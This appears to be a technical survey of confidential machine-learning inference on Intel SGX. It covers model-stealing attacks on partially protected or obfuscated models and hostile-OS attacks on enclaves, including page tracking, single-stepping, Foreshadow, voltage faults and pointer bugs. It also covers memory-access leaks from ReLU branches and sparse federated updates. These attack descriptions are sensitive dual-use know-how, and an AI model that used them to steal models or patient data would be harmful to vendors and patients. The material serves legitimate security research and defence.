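Freezing the early layers reduced accuracy in recognising indoor scenes from 59.7% to 57.1% with one public model and from 62.9% to 60.1% with another. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on other models and data and found an average drop of 34%. The drop may have been larger because they kept only the final layer private, which left the model much less room to adapt.

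### Rebuilding the hidden part from a public model

Many other designers train the whole model on private data and then choose which parts to hide. They assumed that the exposed parts would be of little use without the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on five designs, against an attacker who can download public models.

The attacker first works out the victim's architecture and downloads a public model with the same architecture or an equivalent one. Next, the attacker copies the victim's exposed weights into the public model, leaving the public weights in place of the hidden ones. Finally, the attacker sends the victim a set of images less than 1% the size of its training set and trains the copy on the answers.

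The table shows how accurate the copies were. The averages cover three models and four datasets. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Design | What the enclave holds | Accuracy of copied ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | The whole model | 15.4% | 1.00 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
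| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| Soter | A random 20% of layers; a secret number multiplies the others | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers; the others are disguised | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |

ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, and the attacker recovered 95% of its disguised weights. Zhang and colleagues also used the copies to guess whether a given image had been in the victim's training set. Their guesses were right 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the design, compared with 50% for random guessing. In the hospital example, such an attack could reveal that a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data.

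Putting more of the model in the enclave helps, but the amount needed is hard to predict. With AlexNet, hiding the deepest layers stopped the copying on one dataset once 39% of the computation was inside, but on another the whole model had to be inside. To match full protection against copying, four of the designs needed between 82% and 95% of the computation inside on average, which would leave little for the GPU to do. (ShadowNet has no such setting to adjust.)

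Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to splitting the model after training it. Training on private data changes weights throughout the model, so any later split leaves some private information outside the enclave. Their system, TEESlice, splits the model before this training. It freezes a public model and attaches small pieces called slices, which carry information between nearby layers. It trains only the slices on the private data, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

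The slices and non-linear steps run in the enclave and the frozen public layers run on the GPU, with blinding and Freivalds' test as in Slalom. On average, 4.95% of the computation had to run in the enclave. Copies of TEESlice models were 1.23 times as accurate as copies of fully protected ones, and with more queries Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference. On a desktop computer with SGX, TEESlice classified 42 to 73 images per second with VGG-16, compared with 1.55 when the whole model ran in the enclave and 103 without protection.

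Like eNNclave, TEESlice exposes only public weights, but it spreads its private parts through the network, which helps it keep its accuracy. Both need a suitable public model to start from, so a vendor who trained a classifier from scratch would have to rebuild it around one.

Developers of language models often train small added matrices, called adapters, and leave the original weights unchanged. Keeping all the adapters in an enclave would require passing data between the enclave and the GPU very often. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures which adapters would most help an attacker steal the model and protects only those. This saves time but again leaves some privately trained weights exposed, so its security depends on how well the measurement predicts what an attacker can do.

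### Disguising the weights

Another group of designs gives the GPU all the large weight matrices in disguised form. The GPU multiplies by the disguised weights, and the enclave corrects the result. Papers on these designs write inputs as the rows of a matrix X, so a layer with weight matrix W calculates XW.

The best disguise would be to add a completely random matrix R to the weights. The GPU would return X(W + R), and the enclave would subtract XR. But calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Slalom can prepare its corrections in advance because it knows W beforehand and chooses r itself. Here the correction depends on X, which arrives with each request. Designers have therefore used simpler disguises that the enclave can undo cheaply. Zhou and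 colleagues showed that the disguises in seven published designs all consist of four operations:

| Operation | What the enclave does afterwards | What the attacker can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns of W | Puts the output columns back in order | The direction of every column |
| Multiply each column by a secret number | Divides each output column by that number | The direction of every column |
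| Add a matrix that is mostly zeros | Multiplies X by the few non-zero entries and subtracts | Almost every weight |
| Add a matrix of low rank, whose columns all combine a few secret vectors | Multiplies X by two thin matrices and subtracts | Everything outside the few directions those vectors span |

A column's direction depends on the ratio between its entries, so multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which points the same way. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this to break the disguises. Adapting a public model to a new task barely changes the direction of its columns, so each disguised column still points almost the same way as its public counterpart. The paper's attack, ArrowMatch, pairs the columns by direction, which reveals the secret order. It then estimates the column lengths and trains the copy on a small number of the victim's answers. Against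 five existing disguises, it was almost as effective as stealing an unprotected model.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which turns the columns. It replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is a secret vector that all the columns share, and then shuffles the columns. ArrowMatch gained only about 10% more from this than from a fully protected model. On a machine with SGX, ArrowCloak ran 2.83 times faster than putting the whole model in the enclave.

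In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* by exploiting the shared vector. Because ArrowCloak adds a multiple of the same v to every column, that direction stands out when an attacker analyses the whole matrix at once. The attacker estimates it with singular value decomposition, removes that component from both the disguised and the public columns, and pairs what remains by direction as before. The attack needs no queries to the victim. It paired 99.92% to 100% of the columns correctly, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as their victims on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs.

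Wang and colleagues had also argued that undoing ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Proving this would require showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument goes in the opposite direction, rewriting ArrowCloak's equations to look like learning with errors, which does not show that the two problems are equally hard.

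Using more secret vectors weakens the attack. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 512 in BERT-base, a small language model, the copy's agreement with the victim fell from 95.53% to 48.05%, although the attack still paired 99.98% of the columns. But the correction soon requires too much computation. For an n × n matrix and m secret vectors, the enclave needs 2nm multiplications per row of X, while the layer itself needs n². Many of BERT-base's matrices have n = 768, so with 512 vectors the correction would take more work than computing the layer's multiplication inside the enclave.

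In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on all four operations combined. They report that it extracted accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and two other recent designs, TSQP and LoRO. In *LoRO*, Xiong (2025) had reported that a model protected this way was no easier to copy than a fully protected one. Xiong also reported that inference took 1.49 times as long as without protection, compared with 112 times when the whole model ran in a trusted environment.

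Collapse exploits a precaution in some designs, which change their secret numbers regularly so that an attacker cannot gather many observations of one disguise. The underlying weights stay the same, so an attacker can compare at least four disguised versions of a matrix to work out which columns correspond, find the directions that the added matrices span and subtract them. The attacker then uses the public model to recover the original order and a small amount of training to correct the remaining errors.

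Zhou and colleagues propose two further operations that mix columns and rows. With these in place, Collapse was on average about as effective as an attack on a fully protected model. Zhou and colleagues tested only the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new defence, and ArrowCloak had also performed well against the attack it was designed to stop. They do not claim that their defence is secure in general.

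*MirageNet* (2026) hides an image classifier's filters among decoys and keeps the information needed to separate them in the trusted environment. Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude in *SLIM* that existing methods of disguising a model are either slow or insecure, and propose one meant to avoid both problems.

### Reusing the random numbers

The cost of preparing Slalom's one-time values has led some designers to reuse them. A system can store a few random vectors m₁, …, m_K with their products m₁W, …, m_KW, and make each new mask by combining them:

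m = α₁m₁ + … + α_Km_K.

The enclave picks new numbers α each time and combines the stored products in the same way to get mW without multiplying by the full matrix. But every mask is a combination of the same K vectors. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker who watches enough requests can work out which combinations are possible and use this to remove the masks.

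They first attacked a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which reorders a language model's weights and uses masks to hide the order. They recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and report that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. Unlike ArrowMatch and Collapse, the attack does not need a public version of the model, so training from scratch would not protect the vendor.

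Saini and colleagues also attacked the way Soter and TSQP check the GPU's work. Soter stores ten test inputs with known answers and mixes random combinations of them with the real data. If the GPU gets one wrong, the enclave stops. They found that because the tests are all combinations of the same ten vectors, the attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' test does not have this weakness in Slalom, because the secret vector never leaves the enclave and the enclave checks every result.

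All of these attacks use only information that the GPU receives by design. They do not break SGX itself, so an Intel patch could not stop them.

### Two clouds and a small trusted component

*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes Otak, a system that needs much less from the trusted hardware. It relies mainly on two-party computation, in which two computers compute a result together without either seeing the data. The hospital could split a pixel value of 5 into two random-looking shares, such as 7 and 9, which add up to 5 modulo 11, and send one to each of two cloud companies. Each company could multiply its share by a known weight, and the two results would add up to the right product. Other operations, including the non-linear steps, require the companies to exchange messages, which makes two-party computation slow.

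Otak uses trusted hardware only in a preparatory step, so that the later exchanges need fewer resources. The trusted code has 1,300 lines, about 15 to 29 times fewer than in earlier systems based on trusted hardware. The design also spreads trust over hardware from different vendors, so the data stays confidential even if an attacker breaks one of the trusted environments.

Nawaz and colleagues estimate that Otak's computing and network costs are 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-party systems. Those systems were much slower than an enclave. Tramèr and Boneh noted that Gazelle, a cryptographic system from 2018, took 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of network traffic to classify one small image, while their enclave could run the same model on 450 images per second. Otak requires that the two cloud companies not collude, because their combined shares would reveal the X-rays.

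## Attack experiments by a hostile operating system

The attacks on split models use only what the enclave sends to the GPU. In the experiments below, researchers attacked the enclave itself. They assumed an attacker who controls the rented server's operating system but cannot open its case, and asked how much of an enclave's data that attacker could recover or corrupt.

### Page faults

A page fault reveals which page an enclave needs so that the kernel can supply it. A hostile kernel can deliberately cause these faults by marking pages as missing while leaving them in memory. Each time the enclave tries to access a marked page, the kernel records the page number, restores access and lets the enclave continue.

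The kernel can withhold a page and learn from the resulting fault when the enclave needs it. SGX's table of page owners cannot prevent this, because it lets the processor reject a false mapping but not force the kernel to supply a page. SGX hides the last 12 bits of the faulting address, so the kernel learns which 4 KB page the enclave needed but not which part of it.

Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015), in *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, recovered documents by tracking which memory pages a program accessed. They tested Haven, a Microsoft prototype that runs unmodified Windows programs in enclaves. SGX processors were not yet on sale, so they used an ordinary Core i5-4440 and a version of Haven that worked without SGX. They first studied each program's code to find places where its memory accesses depended on its input. Several functions often share a page, but a sequence of two or three pages was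 usually enough to identify the target function.

| Program | What gave the input away | Recovered from a single run |
|---|---|---|
| FreeType, which draws text | The number of page faults while it drew each character | All of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, without errors |
| Hunspell, a spell checker | The pages it visited to look up each word | 89% of the book's words exactly, and 96% counting words that lost a prefix or suffix |
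| libjpeg, which decodes images | The number of page faults for each block of the image | Outlines, with the main features recognisable in most of 18 images |

The third result is the most relevant to the hospital. The JPEG format divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. For any row or column without variation, libjpeg takes a shortcut that touches fewer data pages than the full calculation. The number of page faults therefore shows how much detail a block contains. Xu and colleagues drew one pixel for each block, and the result resembled the output of an edge detector. From an X-ray of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, the same method would produce an outline of 256 × 256. If the vendor's enclave decoded X-rays with such a library, this outline would leak before the classifier ran.

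The attack made FreeType 3.7 times slower in a test program that only drew text. Drawing 5 KB of text took about half a second under attack, a delay that Xu and colleagues thought could go unnoticed in a cloud.

The 2015 experiment did not use a real SGX chip, but the chips Intel sold kept the part of the design it exploited. Later attacks did not need page faults, because the processor marks a page table entry when a program reads or writes the page, and the kernel can read those marks. Defences that watch for an unusual number of faults miss these attacks.

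### Interrupting after every instruction

Tracking page accesses cannot distinguish two paths through code on the same page. Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx (2017) overcame this with *SGX-Step*, an open-source tool that uses the processor's timer, which the kernel also controls, to interrupt an enclave after each instruction. The timer alone is too imprecise for this, so the tool slows the next instruction by forcing the processor to update a page table entry first. The interrupt then reliably arrives during that instruction.

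*AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 97% of the interrupts in the original tests advanced the enclave by exactly one instruction. The rest arrived too early and did not advance it at all. The attacker can recognise these early interrupts from the page table, and so can count the enclave's instructions exactly.

An exact instruction count reveals a secret bit whenever a program executes, say, five instructions for a 1 and two for a 0. In the CopyCat attack, researchers used such counts to extract complete keys from several cryptographic libraries. A single run of the enclave can be enough for counting attacks, so they work even on keys that a program uses only once. In the Nemesis attack, researchers timed each instruction separately, which revealed some of its operands and whether its data was in the cache.

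### AEX-Notify and its limits

Normally the processor does not notify an enclave that it was interrupted. AEX-Notify, an extension that Intel developed with academic researchers including Van Bulck, makes the processor run a handler inside the enclave before the program continues. The handler loads the pages that the next instruction will need, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for the timer to hit it reliably. If another interrupt arrives in the meantime, the handler starts again. It is also designed to hide from the attacker whether an interrupt hit the handler or the program.

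Constable and colleagues tested AEX-Notify on Ice Lake and Coffee Lake server processors. On Coffee Lake, about 4% of attempts to step a single instruction succeeded without further interference, and the most effective cache interference raised this to 22%. The AEX-Notify handler can work out the memory needs of 98% of the instructions in a sample of real enclave software.

In *AEX-NStep* (October 2025), Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need exact stepping. They used a Core i9-9900K desktop processor with hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core. They ran their own thread beside the enclave to measure how much the two competed for the core's resources. From these measurements, a trained classifier could tell whether an interrupt had hit the handler or the program. They also disabled the core's caches to slow the enclave's instructions. Under these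 conditions, 45% of the interrupts that reached a test program of slow instructions advanced it by exactly one instruction, but none did when the program used the fastest instructions.

The attackers' main target was ECDSA, a digital signature scheme, in an old version of the wolfSSL library. Each signature uses a fresh random number, and the library executes about 50 extra instructions when that number is extremely large, which happens about 15 times in a million. The attackers collected 16 such signatures out of 922,933 in 5 hours and 42 minutes, then calculated the private key from them in another two minutes. They found the vulnerable loop using markers they had placed in the code, whereas a real attacker would have to set up page tracking.

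AEX-Notify still made attacks much slower. To recover a six-letter secret from a badly written comparison function, Dutly and colleagues needed about 3.5 million interrupts and eight hours. Without AEX-Notify, the same attack takes 73 interrupts and less than a second. Disabling the caches also slowed the enclave by a factor of 275 to 500, which users might notice.

### Shared caches and branch history

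An attacker can also observe an enclave through the cache it shares with other programs. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the enclave run, and then times reading the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the enclave used. The resolution is 64 bytes, 64 times finer than a page.

Ordinary cache attacks are noisy because other programs also use the cache, but a hostile kernel can keep those programs off the core. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado observe in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* that the kernel's control of most physical resources puts it in a much better position than an unprivileged attacker. In *Cache Attacks on Intel SGX* (2017), Götzfried, Eckert and colleagues recovered an AES encryption key from an enclave in under ten seconds, after watching an average of 480 encrypted blocks. The enclave used a version of AES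 that looks up values in tables, at positions that depend on the key. Developers can close this leak by using the processor's built-in AES instructions, which need no tables.

To predict branches, processors also record which way recent ones went. *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) describes an attack that exploits SGX's failure to clear this history when an enclave exited. Code outside the enclave could use the leftover predictions to infer which branches the enclave had taken, including branches within one page.

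### How a processor releases data it should withhold

The attacks described so far reveal a secret only if the enclave program's memory accesses, branches or timing vary with it. Transient-execution attacks do not require this variation.

A modern processor may run instructions that read and use a value before it has checked whether the program has permission to read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, and the program never receives the value. But those instructions may already have changed the cache. If they used the forbidden byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to read, the attacker can then time a read from each place. The fast read is from the place already in the cache, which reveals the value of the byte.

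SGX seemed safe from Meltdown, the first well-known attack of this kind, because a forbidden read of enclave memory returns a dummy value. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) showed a way around this protection. The processor substitutes the dummy value only after the ordinary page tables allow the access. If the attacker marks the page as missing, the page-table check fails, but the processor still briefly passes on the real data if it is in the core's first-level cache, where enclave data is unencrypted.

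Foreshadow reads enclave data from the processor's L1 data cache, and a hostile kernel can put the data there with ELDU, the instruction that reloads an evicted page. ELDU decrypts the whole page into the cache. The kernel can therefore evict and reload every page of an enclave running a vendor's X-ray classifier, and read the weights, X-rays and keys while the enclave is idle. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* that the basic attack does not require control of the kernel.

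The researchers then used Foreshadow to extract the sealing key of Intel's quoting enclave. With it, they decrypted the attestation key that the enclave had stored on disk and signed false quotes, which Intel's attestation service accepted. With a stolen attestation key, the attacker in the hospital example could obtain the key to the weights without running the vendor's enclave. EPID signatures are anonymous, which made the theft worse because it could prevent verifiers from singling out the compromised machine.

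Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all Core processors with SGX from the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. Intel's microcode update clears the first-level cache when an enclave exits. This does not protect a running enclave from a second thread on the same core, so Intel also changed attestation to report whether hyperthreading was on.

### Sampling and injecting data

In 2019 several teams found that processors could also leak data from small internal buffers, which hold values moving between the core and the caches. Attackers who sampled these buffers had little control over which data they got. Intel responded with microcode that overwrote the buffers and with new processor designs.

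Overwriting the processor's buffers was not enough to prevent leaks. The CacheOut attack pushed data out of the first-level cache after the processor had overwritten the buffers, then sampled the data as it passed through one of them. In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues (2020) used CacheOut to extract the attestation key from a genuine Intel quoting enclave on a fully updated machine. As with Foreshadow, the victim enclave could be idle. The researchers had to re-enable a processor feature for memory transactions, which a hostile operating system can do.

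The researchers told Intel about the vulnerability in October 2019, and Intel scheduled its microcode fix for 9 June 2020. During those eight months, a verifier that made every check Intel recommended at the time would have accepted vulnerable machines. The first results about SGX became public in January 2020, more than four months before the scheduled fix.

In load value injection, which Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues (2020) described in *LVI*, the attacker puts a chosen value into the leaky buffers that earlier attacks read from, and the enclave briefly calculates with it in place of its own data. This can steer the enclave's code into revealing a secret. Almost any instruction that reads memory might pick up a false value, so the fix was to recompile enclaves with barriers after those instructions. The researchers measured slowdowns of 2 to 19 times when they applied the barriers fully,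 which is a serious drawback for a classifier that reads millions of weights per image.

*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) showed that the gather instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory, could leak old contents of vector registers, the wide registers that hold several numbers for processing at once. Numerical libraries use these registers heavily, so weights and pixels pass through them as well as keys. The leak affected Core processors from the 6th to the 11th generation and third-generation Xeon Scalable servers, the first with large enclave memory. Intel released microcode that blocks the leak and estimated that the fix could slow some workloads by up to 50%.

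### ÆPIC Leak: reading old data directly

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) described a simpler flaw. The kernel can read the registers of each core's interrupt controller as if they were memory, but some addresses in that range have no defined content. On most 10th- to 12th-generation Core processors, and on third-generation Xeon servers, reading those addresses returned old data from the cache hierarchy, including enclave data.

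ÆPIC Leak made the processor return enclave data as the result of an ordinary read, whereas a transient-execution attack has to infer each byte from timing, and noise causes errors. The attack required administrator rights. That requirement protects most users, but not enclaves, which are supposed to withstand a hostile administrator. By controlling what passed through the caches, the attack extracted AES, RSA and SGX attestation keys within seconds. Intel fixed the flaw with microcode and changes to its SGX software. Systems can also switch the interrupt controller to the newer x2APIC mode, which does not use memory addresses.

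The proofs of SGX's isolation do not cover this flaw. The access checks worked as specified, but the data leaked through a part of the chip that the proofs' models do not include.

### Changing results by lowering the voltage

Many Intel processors let system software adjust their voltage, for example to save power. If the voltage is slightly too low for the processor's speed, some calculations produce wrong results while the machine otherwise keeps running. In *Plundervolt* (2019), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this to cause errors in multiplications and AES encryption inside enclaves on Core processors. SGX's memory protection did not detect the errors because the values were already wrong when the processor wrote them to memory.

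One wrong result can reveal an RSA key. An RSA signature s on a message m satisfies sᵉ ≡ m modulo N, where e is public and N is the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, most programs calculate the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, and then combine the halves. If an error affects only the half modulo q, the false signature s′ is still right modulo p. Then p divides s′ᵉ − m but q does not, so

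gcd(s′ᵉ − m, N) = p.

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, N = 33, e = 3 and m = 5. The correct signature is 14, since 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. An error in the second half of the calculation might give 26 instead. Then 26³ − 5 = 17,571, and its greatest common divisor with 33 is 3, one of the secret primes.

The researchers also used errors to make correct code write outside its intended memory. They did not attack a neural network, but inference consists mostly of multiplications, so the same method could corrupt a diagnosis. Making the classifier choose a particular wrong answer would be harder than making it fail at random. Intel's fix disables the voltage control and includes its status in attestation, so owners can no longer lower the voltage to save power or reduce heat.

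### False replies, pointers and signals

A host can exploit bugs in an enclave's code by sending false replies to its requests, even if the processor has no flaws. Checkoway and Shacham (2013) named these Iago attacks, after the character in *Othello*. For example, when an enclave asks for a block of memory outside the enclave, the host can reply with the address of the enclave's own stack. If the enclave does not check the address, it overwrites its own data. Xu and colleagues consider this problem manageable, because Haven made only a few kinds of request to the host and checked each reply.

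Toolkits for building enclaves are supposed to check the data that the host passes in, so that the developer does not have to. Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues examined eight toolkits, most of them for SGX, and found 35 vulnerabilities (*A Tale of Two Worlds*, 2019). A typical one involves a pointer, the address of data that the host wants the enclave to use. If the enclave does not check that this address lies outside its own memory, the host can supply one inside and make the enclave copy out or overwrite its own secrets.

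A check that correctly rejected a bad pointer could still leak enclave secrets. Before rejecting a pointer that led into the enclave, Intel's toolkit measured the length of the text string there by counting bytes until it reached a zero. The attackers used SGX-Step to count the instructions this took, which revealed where the zero bytes in secret memory were. This was enough to recover a full AES key. Intel and other developers released patches.

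*Sigy* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) attacked enclaves through signals, which an operating system sends to notify a program of events such as a division by zero. A program can register a handler, which is code that runs when a signal arrives. The hostile operating system sent fake signals, making handlers run at unexpected times and corrupt the program's state. Seven toolkits and library operating systems were vulnerable, including Gramine, SCONE and Occlum, which most of the machine-learning systems measured above depend on. The attacks leaked secrets from two web servers and falsified results in data-analysis programs.

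For some hardware exceptions, the processor records the cause inside the enclave, so the runtime can reject a false report. It keeps no such record for signals that originate in the kernel, so the runtime has to restrict or refuse them. *KingsGuard* (2026), a proposal for protecting data in vulnerable enclaves, cites SmashEx, a 2021 attack that also exploited exception handling.

### What the defences cost

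| Defence | What it protects against | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode updates | Known transient leaks, ÆPIC Leak and Plundervolt | Restarts, and lower speed for some workloads | Leaks that nobody has reported yet |
| Disabling hyperthreading | Attackers on the same core while the enclave runs | Fewer threads for every program on the machine | Page tracking, and attacks between interruptions |
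| AEX-Notify | Exact single-stepping | Extra work after each interrupt; the developer has to enable it | Approximate stepping if hyperthreading is on; page tracking |
| Barriers against load value injection | False values from leaky buffers | 2 to 19 times slower if applied fully | Other attacks |
| Constant-time code | Leaks through the program's own timing, branches and addresses | Specialist programming, often slower code | Foreshadow and similar attacks, which read memory directly |

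Disabling hyperthreading would stop the published form of AEX-NStep, and a verifier can require this because the setting appears in attestation. Dutly and colleagues point out that the setting applies to the whole machine, so the cloud company's other customers also lose performance. They suggest disabling hyperthreading only on cores that run enclaves, or hiding all of a core's performance counters from the host. Both would require changes by Intel. Preventing the host from interrupting enclaves would remove the problem, but an enclave could then keep the host from taking back the processor.

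*TLBlur* (Vanoverloop, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against page tracking built on AEX-Notify. Its compiler adds code that records which pages the enclave uses. After each interrupt, the enclave reloads the address translations for its most recent pages, so the kernel sees a group of pages and cannot tell which one the program needed. Vanoverloop and colleagues say that earlier defences mainly detect attacks or depend on impractical annotations or hardware that does not exist. TLBlur runs on processors already on sale, but recording page use takes time, and the enclave can hide only as many pages as it reloads.

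Constant-time code has branches, memory addresses and instruction timings that do not depend on secrets. Cryptographers write encryption routines this way. A classifier's matrix multiplications may come close without special effort, but the image decoder that runs before them usually does not.

### Whose problem side channels are

Intel has held that "preventing side channel attacks is a matter for the enclave developer", as quoted by van Schaik and colleagues. One argument for this position is that a processor cannot identify which of a program's memory accesses are secret, and hiding all of them would slow every enclave. Intel had also said that it aimed to protect against side channels at the level of cache lines, so it may have considered page tracking too coarse to matter.

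One objection is that few developers can do what Intel asks. Constable and colleagues, five of whom worked for Intel, acknowledge that constant-time programming is hard to apply on a large scale and has not spread much beyond cryptography. Other researchers found a cache leak in Intel's own quoting enclave that weakened the anonymity of EPID. Xu and colleagues saw running existing programs unchanged as the point of systems like Haven, and doubted that this goal was still tenable if those programs had to be rewritten to hide their memory accesses.

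The other objection is that enclave developers could not have prevented transient-execution attacks such as Foreshadow and CacheOut, which worked on idle enclaves with no bugs. Intel accepted responsibility for these leaks and patched them. It then developed AEX-Notify, which addresses a problem it had assigned to developers. Intel has therefore done more than its written policy requires, but a hospital can hold it only to that policy, which makes the software vendor responsible for defending against page tracking and cache attacks.

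### Processors now on sale

Intel has dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors, so buyers today will mostly find it in fifth-generation Xeon or Xeon 6 servers. Many of the most damaging experiments used older chips.

| Attack | Hardware on which researchers or Intel confirmed it | Position on current Xeon servers |
|---|---|---|
| Page tracking | Any processor with SGX | Still possible; the enclave's software has to defend itself |
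| Shared caches | Any processor with SGX | Still possible, for the same reason |
| Exact single-stepping | Processors with SGX, before AEX-Notify | AEX-Notify prevents it if the developer enables it |
| AEX-NStep | Core i9-9900K | Not demonstrated; hyperthreading is a precondition |
| Foreshadow | Skylake and Kaby Lake Core processors | Intel changed the hardware |
| Downfall | 6th- to 11th-generation Core, third-generation Xeon | Not affected |
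| ÆPIC Leak | 10th- to 12th-generation Core, third-generation Xeon | Confirmed only on older designs |
| Plundervolt | 6th- to 10th-generation Core, Xeon E | Confirmed only on other product lines |
| False replies, pointers and signals | Any processor | Depends on the version of the enclave's toolkit |

A rented server may well be older than those now on sale. Third-generation Xeons needed fixes for Downfall and ÆPIC Leak, and another in 2025 for Indirect Target Selection, so the vendor has to check the patch status in each attestation quote.

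Researchers continue to find new leaks in processors generally. In September 2026, Kovacs reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the research group VUSec had found one called Branch Target Reuse. It targets just-in-time compilers, which produce machine code while a program runs, in web browsers, language runtimes and the operating system kernel. An enclave that contained such a language runtime would have the same kind of code inside it, but this does not establish that an attacker could exploit it there.

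According to *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026), Intel has promised security updates for SGX until the early 2030s. Updates can close leaks like Foreshadow after someone reports them, but they will not stop the kernel from tracking which pages an enclave accesses, because it does this through the page tables it uses to manage the enclave's memory.

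## Experiments on what memory accesses reveal about models and data

An attacker who controls the kernel can track which pages and cache lines an enclave uses, but this reveals a secret only if the program's memory accesses depend on it. In an encryption routine, the secret is a short key, and the attacker usually needs nearly all of it. A machine-learning program has much larger secrets, but a rough copy of them is often enough. A blurred X-ray can still show a disease, and a stolen model is useful if most of its answers are right. The attacker can also train a second model to infer secrets from these accesses, without having to understand the victim's code.

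Most of a neural network's work reveals little. A dense matrix product multiplies every input by every weight in a fixed order, so it touches the same addresses for every X-ray, as Lee and colleagues argued. But several common operations are different:

| Operation | What determines the addresses | What an observer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix product, average pooling | The sizes of the layers | The architecture |
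| Activation or maximum pooling, if the code uses a branch | The signs or order of the values | Which neurons are active |
| Decision tree | The result of each test | The path taken, and so roughly what the input looks like |
| Adding up sparse updates | The positions of the non-zero entries | Which weights a client's data changed most |
| Looking up a token in a table | The token | The text |

### Predicting a diagnosis from branches

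ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. In the Torch framework, the code tests each value and overwrites it only if it is at or below the threshold, so the processor takes different paths for active and inactive neurons. Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), in *Privado*, used this to predict a classifier's answers:

1. The attacker, posing as an ordinary customer, sends the classifier images and records each answer and the branch taken at each neuron.
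2. The attacker trains a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to predict the answer from the branches in the last ReLU layer.
3. When another customer sends an encrypted image, the attacker records the branches and predicts the answer.

After 10,000 training images, the predictions were right for 97% of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 71% of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the victim models were 99% and 79% accurate. In the hospital example, the attacker would learn the likely diagnosis without seeing the X-ray.

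These figures are for an attacker who sees every address. Grover and colleagues call this the worst case, but they explain how a kernel could collect similar information by giving the enclave only one page of memory at a time.

The leak also depends on how the compiler translates ReLU. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows output from two model compilers, TVM and Glow, that uses a single "maximum" instruction with no branch. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) found activation functions with input-dependent memory accesses throughout popular machine-learning frameworks, sometimes in the underlying mathematical libraries. *CIPHERSTEAL* is therefore too broad when it describes neural networks in general as having fixed memory accesses and control flow.

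The same paper describes using such functions to recover a network's weights from SGX. For example, a neuron with one input x computes wx + b, which changes sign at x = −b/w. If w = 2 and b = −3, the branch flips at x = 1.5. An attacker who can choose x and see the branch can halve the range containing this point with each query, so ten queries narrow it by a factor of 1,024. Locating the point gives the ratio of b to w, which the attacker can combine with other observations. The paper recommends that developers check machine-learning code for side channels as strictly as they check cryptographic libraries.

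### Diagnoses from compressed training updates

In federated learning, the format of the clients' updates affects what the server can learn while its enclave combines them. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) prove in *OLIVE* that the usual way of adding up full updates makes the same memory accesses whatever the updates contain. But clients often reduce network traffic by sending only the largest entries, as pairs of a position and a value. To add the pair (5,210, 0.03), the enclave has to write to entry 5,210 of the total, so the memory address reveals the position.

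The positions are informative because images with the same label tend to change the same weights most. In the attack, the server takes its own labelled images, calculates which weights each label would change most, and compares these positions with the ones it saw a client use. One measure of similarity between two sets of positions A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all the positions that appear in both. This simple comparison often worked about as well as a trained neural network.

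In one experiment, each client had images from two of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and sent 1.25% of its update. The attack identified the classes with about 90% accuracy or higher. When clients sent only 0.3%, it almost always succeeded, since heavier compression leaves the entries most closely tied to the labels. The attack became less reliable at finding all of a client's labels as the number of labels grew.

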